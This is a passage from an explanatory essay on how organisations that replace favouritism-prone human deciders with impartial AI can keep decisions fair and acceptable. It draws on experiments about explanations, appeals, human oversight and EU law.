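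Asking people to justify their preferences may filter out some favouritism without a ban. In interviews about kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some participants changed their minds about whether a factor mattered as they tried to justify it, including two who did so about whether a patient had dependants. But no participant was defending their own group, and people who are may find reasons for their loyalty more easily than they give it up.

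### Choosing without knowing one's place

Another approach leaves people's preferences alone but hides the facts they would need to favour themselves. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the principles of a just society this way, from behind a "veil of ignorance", as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three other players, who were really computer programs, and an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

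In four of the five studies, people who did not know their field were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the second study, with 890 people, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. People may need to read a description of a principle before they think about whether it is fair.

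Afterwards, the researchers gave everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would want for another round. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their principle and would now lose by it. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now had a good field, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Choosing behind the veil did not make people more likely to keep the other principle, the largest harvest. Among people who had chosen that principle and now had a poor field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept it.

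Part of the gap between 66% and 30% may come from who was in each group. People who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst-off, so unsurprisingly many dropped the idea once they had a good field. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to the principle. The effect did not appear when participants knew that the other players were bots. Still, the second question was worth asking, since Boston's parents revolted only once they saw their own school's new times.

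With the 20 places, a veil would remove people's selfish reason for favouritism without giving them a selfish reason to oppose it. Someone with an even chance of being in either group has a 20% chance of a place under impartiality. Under the old favouritism her chance is half of 28% plus half of 12%, which is also 20%. To oppose favouritism, she would have to care about something other than her own odds, such as fairness between the groups. Weidinger and colleagues' results suggest that she might. In their first study, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in their choices, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk.

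A researcher can hide which field a player will get, but a town can't make residents forget that they live there. It could ask them to imagine not knowing, though they could easily ignore that instruction, or it could consult people with no connection to the town. Those outsiders would be more impartial, but the residents might then complain, with some justification, that they weren't consulted.

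### A priority that everyone can see

The third possibility is to allow some favouritism and write it down. Suppose the office reserves 4 of the 20 places for the decider's group and splits the other 16 about evenly between that group and everybody else. The group gets about 12 places in total, and the others get about 8.

| Rule | Group's places | Success rate | Others' places | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
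| Group always first | 20 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Private favouritism | 14 | 28% | 6 | 12% |
| 4 places reserved | 12 | 24% | 8 | 16% |
| Impartial | 10 | 20% | 10 | 20% |

The reservation halves the gap in success rates, from 16 percentage points to 8. But its size matters more than its openness, since reserving 8 places would give the group 14 and reproduce the old favouritism exactly. A written rule lets people see the number, argue about it and set a limit, which a rejected applicant can't do with a manager's private sympathies.

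The wording has to be exact. A rule of "at least 4 places for the group" would almost never change anything, because an ordinary lottery gives the group about 10. To give the group 12 places and the others 8 on average, the office must first fill the 16 open places from everybody, then give the last 4 to members of the group who missed out. If it fills the reserved places first, only 46 members are left to compete with the 50 others, and the group's expected total drops to 11.7.

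*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two kinds of priority that public agencies use: strict ranking, which serves everybody in the top category before anyone in the next, and fixed shares, which give each category a set proportion of the resources. It shows that strict ranking can make the relative gap between people's chances grow without limit as resources run short. Fixed shares prevent this, but reserving a fixed number of places does not. If budget cuts left only 10 places and the office still reserved 4, the group would get 7 and the others 3, the same ratio as under private favouritism. Reserving a fifth of the places would give 6 and 4, and the ratio would stay at 3 to 2 whatever the budget.

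A written priority still needs a reason that the other applicants could accept, such as a promise or a contribution. Suppose the group's members paid for 4 extra places, making 24, and the office reserved those 4 for them. The group would get 14 places and keep its old success rate of 28%, while everybody else would get 10 and keep the 20% they get under impartial allocation. Reserving the extra places is much easier to defend than taking 4 from the original 20. One way to test a proposal is to require a separate majority in each group, so that the people who gain from it cannot pass it alone.

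Nobody seems to have tested whether a stated priority makes an AI's decisions more acceptable. Such a priority might please the favoured group but put off everyone else, since participants in Lima and colleagues' study thought algorithms that prioritised any group were less fair than one that treated groups equally. An experiment could present participants with the last three rules in the table, tell only half the participants the reason for the reservation, and compare how applicants from each group and onlookers react.

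The law also forbids stated priorities for some groups. In the United States, for example, federal law generally forbids employers with 15 or more staff from preferring applicants because of their race, religion, sex or national origin. A priority for local residents may be lawful, but a court could strike it down if it served to keep out people of a particular race. An unlawful preference is still unlawful if it is kept private, so an office that finds one in a model of its participants' wishes has to remove it, however many participants voted for it.

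## What explanations can and cannot repair

Once an office has settled on a rule, it has to tell people how the rule affected them. A rejected applicant often gets one sentence of regret. A fuller letter might make her more willing to accept the same decision, and it would be much cheaper than redesigning the system. But it might also lead people to accept a system that doesn't deserve their acceptance.

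The office could explain four different things:

- the reasons for this decision, such as a requirement the applicant didn't meet
- how the system works, including what information it uses and how often it is wrong
- how the system compares with the people who used to decide
- what the old favouritism was worth, and to whom

### One refusal, five letters

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of giving reasons for decisions on 4,250 people in Germany. Every participant read three stories in which a public body refused a request. In one, an Afghan asylum seeker asked to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lived. In another, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of home. In the third, a graduate in business psychology applied for a master's degree in psychology.

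Half the participants read letters signed by an official, and the other half read that the decision had been made "completely automatically and without human involvement". The letters also differed in how they explained the decision. One version gave only the refusal. A second added that the refusal followed the applicable regulations, which explains nothing. A third gave the general rule. The last two also applied the rule to the person, either by naming the reason for the refusal (the graduate had only 8 credits in biological psychology) or by saying what would have changed the result (with 10 credits she would have got in).

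Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The table shows the average of the two ratings. In the paper's appendix, the figures for automated decisions in the last two rows seem to be swapped, so the table follows the differences reported in the main text.

| Contents of the letter | Signed by an official | Automated | Gap |
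|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| General rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | 3.98 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Rule and reason in this case | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Giving people reasons about their own case closed between 60% and 70% of the gap in ratings between human and automated decisions. Reasons raised the ratings of both, but raised those of automated decisions more. An automated letter with such reasons scored well above a letter signed by an official that gave none, so an agency that cares about perceived fairness might gain more by adding reasons to its letters than by keeping an official to sign them. As Henning and Langenbach point out, German law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, although reasons seem to help automated decisions most.

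The remaining gap varied by decision. It was only 0.06 or 0.08 points for the master's degree, but still 0.26 or 0.36 for daycare and about 0.2 for the asylum seeker. The researchers count the asylum gap as closed because it could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 0.4.

The general rule helped little in the graduate's case, and Henning and Langenbach suggest that the letter may have been too long. Another possible reason is that stating a rule without explaining how it was applied can make a correct decision look like a mistake. The rule set a grade limit of 2.10, and she had 1.90, which is better in the German system. Anyone who compared the two numbers would have seen that she met the limit, and would have had to guess which other requirement she had failed.

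Even the best letter only brought ratings to about the middle of the scale. Participants were onlookers, and nobody in the stories had lost an advantage their group had held. Since the human and the computer reached the same decision in every version, the experiment shows that giving reasons can reduce the loss of legitimacy that comes from using a machine, but it provides no evidence about the loss that comes from impartiality.

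Refusals are harder to explain for the 20 places. An applicant who loses a lottery among equals hasn't missed a requirement, as the graduate did by two credits, so the office can only tell her where she came in the draw. Henning and Langenbach studied decisions with clear criteria and leave open what effect reasons would have where the criteria are more contested.

### True details about a bad model

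Explaining how a system works, rather than giving reasons for one decision, can leave people worse informed. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

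The researchers showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the computer scientists behind the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the real exam results of three similar people. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

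People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. Ratings of its fairness across races rose from 3.9 out of 7 with the least information to 4.8 in the other two versions. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics didn't change reliably. Each version had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Nobody worked out the rule, but 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other versions.

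Long or complicated explanations lowered trust in a 2016 study by René Kizilcec, which Henning and Langenbach cite. But if irrelevant detail can raise trust in a model like this one, an office can't treat rising trust as a sign that people understand its system.

Reasons for a single decision can mislead too. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. That is true, but Bob doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, and by that standard he should have given her the second explanation, which changes only one.

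Hinns and colleagues found that outside auditors would struggle to catch Bob even with full access to his procedure, because so many true explanations are usually available. They recommend deciding in advance how an explanation will be chosen. An office could also tell every applicant whether the result would have been different if only her group had changed. That would have exposed Bob, but it would miss a system that favours a group through something else, such as the certificate that its members can more easily afford.

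### Comparing the software with people

In 2026 the political scientist Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues published an experiment on the effect of comparing AI with human deciders. The polling company YouGov asked roughly 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. The researchers randomly varied which question came first.

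People worried less about discrimination by AI if they had first answered a question about human recruiters, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. They also worried more about human recruiters if they had answered the question about AI first, according to the university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. Neither announcement gives the size of these shifts, so they could be too small to matter to a recruitment office.

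Stoeckel thinks the comparison draws attention to human failings. That is plausible, but people may also be keeping their second answer close to their first. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who consider each decider alone rate their worry at 6 out of 10 for AI and 4 for humans. Someone who starts with AI answers 6 and then, to be consistent, 5 for humans. Someone who starts with humans answers 4 and then 5 for AI. Worry about AI is then lower when rated second, and worry about humans is higher, as the researchers found, even though nobody has thought about human bias. A version of the study in which some people read about biased recruiters without rating them would help distinguish these explanations.

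People changed their view of AI without learning anything about a particular system. Stoeckel warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could therefore talk about human failings and never show that their own system is fair. Such a campaign might also hide real discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* links the weaker outrage at algorithms to a belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. A reminder about prejudiced humans would presumably sharpen the contrast between humans and machines.

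### When the groups differ

Comparing groups can change what people consider fair. If an outcome is more common in one group than another, a system that applies the same rule to everyone will usually have different error rates for the two groups. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. It makes unequal error rates hard to interpret, because they could come from bias or from a real difference between the groups.

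Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked people about software that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on Race B 78%. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems. One was right 88% of the time for both races, another was right 83% for both, and the third kept the gap between 88% and 78%.

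When the separate models did equally well, participants thought it fairer for the final system to treat the races equally. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They clearly preferred it to a system that gave both races the average accuracy. Its lead over the system that was right 88% of the time for everyone was less certain, but even a tie would be strange, because that system would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the original figures as a baseline. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the 88% system.

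The supposed cause of the difference also mattered. If the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, participants no longer had a clear preference among the three systems. They seem to have suspected that the other race did worse only because nobody had collected enough data about it. When the race with less data had the more accurate model, they mostly preferred to keep the difference.

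Information about group differences can shift judgements of fairness, at least among people like those surveyed. The researchers recruited mainly people with technical training, between November 2023 and January 2024, and kept only 85 of the 380 who started the survey. Diagnosing one patient's cancer accurately also takes nothing from another patient, whereas giving someone one of 20 places leaves fewer for everyone else.

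An office could misuse this effect. If it told applicants that 60% of one group and 40% of the other were suitable, many might accept unequal selection rates as natural. But if the office had measured suitability by the costly certificate, the figures would make its bias look like a fact about the applicants. Anyone who publishes a difference between groups therefore needs to explain how they measured it and what might have caused it.

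### Informing and persuading

When an office explains a decision, it informs people if it chooses what to say to help them judge the decision, and persuades them if it chooses what to say to win their agreement. Persuasion can be acceptable, as when officials argue openly for a rule they believe in, but it becomes manipulation when it works only because people don't know what the officials left out.

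One way to tell what an explanation can repair is to ask whether the office could truthfully say the same thing if its AI were biased. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is impartial. Learning that human recruiters favour members of their own group should leave her estimate at 50%, because this is true whether or not the AI is biased, and so isn't evidence about the AI. If the AI then passes an independent audit that 90% of impartial systems and 30% of biased ones pass, her estimate should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

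Human bias is relevant to whether people or software should decide. Someone making that choice needs to know that the old staff gave 14 of the 20 places to their own group, but she also needs the software's record, measured in the same way. A comparison that mentions only the human failings will raise acceptance of an AI whether it is impartial or biased.

The sentence about "applicable regulations" fails the same test, because a biased office could print it just as easily. Yet it raised fairness ratings by 0.41 points in signed letters and 0.28 in automated ones. In the signed letters to the graduate, it raised them about as much as reasons about her own case did. An office that tested different letters and kept whichever got the best ratings for the least effort might well choose the letter with that sentence.

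A better test is whether a letter helps people tell good decisions from bad ones. The office could show volunteers a mix of correct decisions and decisions with a deliberate mistake, such as a miscounted credit. A good explanation would raise acceptance of the correct decisions and lower acceptance of the mistaken ones. Correll and colleagues' charts would have failed this test, because they increased people's trust in a model that deserved none.

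### What the old favouritism was worth

Telling people about past favouritism may not change their minds. Lima and colleagues found that two paragraphs about historical discrimination made no significant difference to how people rated algorithms. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, many people went on believing that equality would harm their group even when the figures showed otherwise. Perhaps giving reasons for a decision works better because people learn something new about one case, whereas most already have a view about discrimination.

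Nobody seems to have tested whether telling previously favoured applicants about their old advantage makes them more willing to give it up. It might make them less willing, by showing them exactly what they have lost. The case for telling them is that they are entitled to know about a change that affected their chances.

The office can also give rejected applicants a more precise explanation than "your chances were better before". Suppose the AI puts the 100 qualified applicants in random order and the first 20 happen to include 10 from each group. If the office had used the same order but kept its old division, which gave the favoured group 14 places, the 11th to 14th members of that group would also have got in. The other 36 rejected members would have missed out either way, and the office can tell them so.

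This is an estimate, because the old staff didn't choose in random order. If their choices had nothing to do with this year's draw, each of the group's 40 rejected members would have had the same 28% chance. The office has to state this assumption along with the result.

### A letter to someone who would have got in

Suppose the favoured group consists of people who went to Northgate School, like most of the office's staff. Ms Morgan is 12th among the Northgate applicants in the draw and 23rd overall. With invented figures, her letter might read:

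> Dear Ms Morgan,
>
> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a place. Our AI system found that 100 applicants met the entry standard. It put them in random order, without using their schools, and we offered places to the first 20. You were 23rd.
>
> Until last year, our staff chose. Northgate applicants usually received 14 of the 20 places, although they were only half of those qualified. This year they received 10. If we had kept the old division and followed this year's order, you would have had a place and somebody else would not. We cannot know whom our staff would have chosen. We ended the old division because we had no good reason for it.
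>
> Our checks found that the system had wrongly rejected 4% of qualified Northgate applicants and 5% of other qualified applicants. The figures for our staff were 3% and 9%.
>
> The admissions director is responsible for this decision. If you think we have made a mistake, please write to her by 30 June.

The letter has to tell Ms Morgan that software made the selection, what rule it followed and how the rule applied to her. It also has to explain what she lost because of the change and what assumption that conclusion rests on. The office's lawyers may want to delete the second paragraph, since it admits to favouritism that earlier applicants could complain about. But the office would then be withholding the fact that matters most to her.

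The software wrongly rejected slightly more Northgate applicants than the staff did, so Ms Morgan's group was judged a little less accurately, as well as losing its advantage. An office that printed only the improvement from 9% to 5% would be choosing its evidence the way Bob did.

This candour could make the letter less popular. In *For me or against me?*, people's greater readiness to accept bad news from an AI shrank when they were reminded that AI can be biased. If Ms Morgan would accept the decision partly because she thinks the software makes no mistakes, the office has no right to that part of her acceptance. She also needs the error rates to help her decide whether it is worth writing to the director.

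## Appeals and human oversight

Ms Morgan's letter invites her to write to the admissions director if she thinks the office has made a mistake. The director might find that the software misread a certificate, and correct the error. But if the director went to Northgate School herself, she might also find a reason to give Ms Morgan a place. Most people want someone like the director involved in decisions about them, but a director who can correct the software can also bring back the favouritism that the office had removed.

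### What job-seekers want

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied in who decided and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). Some offered an explanation, an independent audit for bias, an opt-out (a human evaluation from the start) or an appeal (a second look by a human after a rejection). The researchers randomized each feature to estimate how much it raised the chance that a participant chose a system.

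| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human chooses among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants valued having a human in charge about as much as sparing 20 in every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. They valued it nearly as much when the AI screened applicants first, which is odd because a human who sees only those who pass can't reverse the AI's wrongful rejections. They preferred a human who saw everyone by only 3 points, and this preference did not grow as the system made more mistakes.

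None of the descriptions mentioned favouritism, so some participants may have wanted a human because they hoped that person would be sympathetic. Many participants seemed to hope for this in the 2022 experiment, where the humans were openly biased.

### Why an appeal was worth the same at every error rate

People may want an appeal because it could change the result (the control account of procedural justice) or because it treats them as someone worth listening to (the standing account). Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Among 100 qualified applicants, appeals would reverse 5 rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Someone who cares only about correcting mistakes should value an appeal about three times as much under the worse system, while someone who wants to be listened to might value it equally under both.

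The effect of offering an appeal rose by only 0.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates, and the data make a change of more than about 2 points in either direction unlikely. The opt-out and the audit kept their value too. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simple wish to correct errors can't explain why people want these features, and that the results fit the standing account.

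They also point out other explanations. Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company whose system made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than its stated error rate implied.

People comparing two lists of six features may simply have counted the attractive ones. If so, a feature would add the same amount whatever else was on the list, as the opt-out did. The chance to ask for a human should matter most when the AI would otherwise decide alone, but it added just as much when a human was already going to decide. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't regard accuracy as a substitute for an appeal, but weaker evidence that they want the appeal as a mark of respect. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment, in which people gave views that could not change the decision, supports the standing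 account more directly.

Participants also rated employers' right to use AI for these decisions at an average of 2.85 out of 5, and their own intention to apply to such employers at 3.24. As in the loan game, people may keep applying to a system they don't accept.

### People checking AI, and AI checking people

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), a study for the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, compared four ways of dividing decisions between humans and AI. Its 1,598 American participants read about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. Each participant saw the same arrangement in all three stories.

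| Who decides | All three stories | School admissions | Police searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 5.15 | 4.51 |
| Human who studies every case and also uses an algorithm | 5.20 | 5.29 | 5.02 |
| Human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.74 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.70 | 4.50 |

People thought the fairest procedure was a human who used an algorithm but also studied every case, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They disliked letting the algorithm decide alone, but this had little to do with accuracy, since they expected it to be about as accurate as a human alone. For police searches, they thought a human officer was no fairer than an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this reflects a loss of trust in American police.

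Across the three stories, participants rated a human who usually relied on the algorithm about as highly as a human working alone. An agency could apparently win much of the approval that human involvement brings by employing an official who rarely reviews cases. For school admissions, however, participants clearly preferred a board that did its own work.

People also want AI to check human decisions. Wang and Dietvorst's *Neither Biased Algorithms nor Biased Humans are Desirable* presents three studies with 2,411 participants, in which the human, the AI, both or neither was described as biased. In one study, 804 people rated whether a judge should consult an AI before sentencing, from 1 (strongly in favour) to 6 (strongly against). The average was 4.10 when neither was biased, so people leaned against it, and 2.69 when only the judge was biased. In another, 801 people chose whether someone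 grading essays for a prize should consult an AI. If only the grader was biased, 73% said yes, compared with 55% if neither was, 49% if both were and 44% if only the AI was.

These participants seem to have wanted whichever party was impartial to restrain the other. But real officials aren't labeled as biased, and a judge who consults an impartial AI can still ignore it.

### When officials ignore the advice

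Kentucky's judges had that freedom. After an arrest, a judge may demand money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains how the state scored defendants in 2011. Officials added up points for the answers to 12 questions, such as whether the person had failed to appear in court before, and told the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk.

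Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to pay rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of that rise may have come from judges who started looking at risk levels only when the law told them to. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Officials had not changed how they calculated risk. Albright attributes the increase to judges feeling safer being lenient once they could share the blame if something went wrong.

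Judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they ignored the lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap.

This could have happened even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge follows 80% of lenient recommendations and another follows 40%, whatever the defendant's race. Each has 100 defendants with lenient recommendations, of whom 10 are Black in the first court and 50 in the second. Across both courts, 66% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants get the leniency that the law recommends. Hiding defendants' race from these two judges would not change the gap, but getting them to follow the same rule would close it.

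In Virginia, judges began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The scores were supposed to help them keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced sentences, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

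They found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities statewide. But in the courts that responded most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score.

Yet some of the judges' departures from the advice were defensible. The algorithm gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, whereas judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson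 and Doleac (2024) conclude that full compliance would have put fewer people behind bars overall but led to longer sentences for the young. Banning all overrides would have stopped judges from favouring white defendants, but it would also have stopped them from showing leniency to young defendants.

### An impartial AI in partial hands

The Kentucky and Virginia scores were simple tools from before today's AI, and neither was designed to equalise outcomes between groups. A 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to the case of an impartial AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 Italians and Germans did sums for five minutes and played a game that tested whether they would return borrowed money. Then 1,411 professionals in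 human resources and banking chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

A third of the professionals had no help. Another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from an AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the two groups with advice which kind of AI they had.

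The professionals were no more likely to follow the impartial AI than the discriminatory one. Without help, they had favoured women and Germans overall. With the impartial AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Each nationality tended to prefer its own, and personal preferences affected their choices as much with the impartial AI as without any AI. This favouritism was costly, because most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

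Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the impartial AI to suit their own preferences. The professionals may also have paid little attention to the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Either way, human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination, as the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) says.

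Human oversight can also make outcomes more equal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues of an algorithm that helps child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The workers who took the calls reduced the racial gap that the algorithm would have produced by itself.

These results are compatible, because overrides pull decisions away from the software and towards the people who oversee it. In the simplest model, reviewers follow their own inclinations in a share *w* of cases and the AI in the rest:

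*Gap between groups = w × (reviewers' gap) + (1 − w) × (AI's gap)*

The old admissions staff gave Northgate 14 places and everyone else 6, a gap of 8. Suppose the same staff now oversee the AI and decide as they used to a quarter of the time. If the AI is impartial, its gap is zero, and they create a gap of 2, or 11 places to 9. If the AI favours Northgate by 16 places to 4, a gap of 12, they reduce the gap to 11. Human overrides are therefore more likely to help when the AI is biased than when it is impartial. An impartial AI can still misread a form, and somebody has to correct that, but they don't need a general power to choose who is admitted.

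A few overrides can also completely undo the AI's impartiality. If the AI offers 10 places to each group, a member of staff can withdraw 4 offers from other applicants and give those places to Northgate applicants. This changes 8 of the 100 decisions and restores the old split of 14 to 6. The office could still truthfully report that its staff agreed with the AI in 92% of cases.

### What European law requires

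Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

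These rights apply only when no human meaningfully takes part in the decision. If an official makes the final choice, an applicant can't use Article 22 to contest it. The article therefore gives a cautious organisation a reason to let an official decide, which leaves the most room for favouritism, and to offer rejected applicants nothing.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and school admissions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a human to make every decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's explicit mention of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 14 does not mention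 the opposite danger, that an overseer might reject sound advice to help her own group, although its general aim of protecting fundamental rights would cover it.

Organisations don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

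Wang and colleagues explain that New York City's Local Law 144 requires hiring software to undergo a bias audit, the feature that job-seekers valued least. Employers must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one.

### Five ways to involve a person

An office that wants human oversight without the old favouritism can choose among several designs, and can combine most of them.

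| Design | What it gives | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes every final decision | The feature job-seekers valued most | Staff can redirect any of the 20 places |
| A human reviews appeals only | A way to correct individual mistakes | Confident applicants may appeal more, and reviewers may sympathise with their own group |
| Reviewers cannot see group membership | Less opportunity for favouritism | Other details reveal the group, and reviewers can't notice a rule that harms one |
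| Reviewers give written reasons for overrides | A record that others can check | Vague reasons, or agreement with the AI to avoid paperwork |
| An auditor compares overrides by group | Evidence of patterns that no applicant can see | Small numbers hide bias, and the result comes too late for those it harmed |

People like a human to have the final say, but this can make decisions less accurate as well as less impartial. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which adding a human made people more willing to use an automated system but reduced its accuracy.

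Reviewing only appeals limits the damage, especially if the office decides whether it made a mistake separately from who gets a place. At the error rates in Ms Morgan's letter, roughly five qualified applicants a year never enter the draw. A successful appeal should give each of them the 20% chance they missed rather than a guaranteed place, so the office would need about one extra place a year. A reviewer who wanted to favor an unqualified friend could give him only a one-in-five chance. The reviewer could not help Ms Morgan, who was in the draw and came 23rd.

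This would disappoint applicants who wanted a human to choose, but perhaps not by much. If the effects in the job-seekers' experiment can be added together, an appeal, an explanation and an audit make a system 35 points more likely to be chosen. The total is closer to 30 if the AI decides alone, because participants seemed to value these features slightly less without a human decision-maker. That is still about as much as a human final say adds by itself. The sum is rough and the choices were hypothetical, but it suggests that an office can offer applicants most of what they want without letting staff decide who is selected.

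But the appeal has to be easy to use. If Northgate's parents know how to write a persuasive letter and other parents don't, even a perfectly fair reviewer will correct more of the mistakes made against Northgate applicants. The office could avoid this by rechecking a random sample of all rejections from each group. It should also answer appeals quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

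Hiding group membership from reviewers is an obvious precaution, since the professionals in the European experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality on the screen. A clerk could remove the school's name from Ms Morgan's certificate before the reviewer checks it. But her address might still reveal her group, and the reviewer would learn more by meeting her. Blind review is therefore hard to combine with an interview, which is how many people would most like to be heard. A reviewer who doesn't know applicants' groups also can't spot the bias in a rule like the certificate requirement, so someone else in the office needs the group data to check for such bias.

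Written reasons help only if someone can check them. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they could judge applicants' "soft" qualities better than an AI could. They may be right, but a biased reviewer would also write "she seemed a better fit". The office could accept only reasons that a colleague can verify, such as a missing document or a miscounted credit. In Virginia, though, that restriction would have ruled out leniency toward young people. If reviewers keep finding the same good reason to depart from the rule, the office should consider adding it to the rule, so that it benefits everyone the rule covers and not only those who get a sympathetic reviewer.

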